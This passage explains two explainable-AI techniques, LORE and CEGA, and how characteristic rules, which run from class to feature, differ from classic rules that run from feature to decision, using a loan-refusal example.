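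LORE, which Guidotti and colleagues also introduced in 2018, is closer to a local version of TREPAN. It uses a genetic algorithm to generate inputs similar to the case, runs the black box on them and trains a decision tree on its outputs. The case's path through the tree gives a rule for the decision, and nearby paths to other outcomes show what changes to the case would lead to a different decision. Guidotti and colleagues had surveyed both TREPAN and LIME, so some influence from both is plausible.

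More recent work also goes from local explanations back to general rules. *Explaining Predictions by Characteristic Rules* (Alkhatib, Boström and Vazirgiannis, 2024) introduces CEGA, which collects explanations of many single predictions and looks for features that often occur together in them. Its characteristic rules run from the class to the features, as in "if the network refuses a loan applicant, the applicant has usually missed a payment". A rule extracted in the 1990s would run the other way, from the missed payment to the refusal. The direction matters because a feature that is common among refused applicants may have no effect on the decision. If 80 per cent of refused applicants rent their homes, 80 per cent of approved applicants may rent too.
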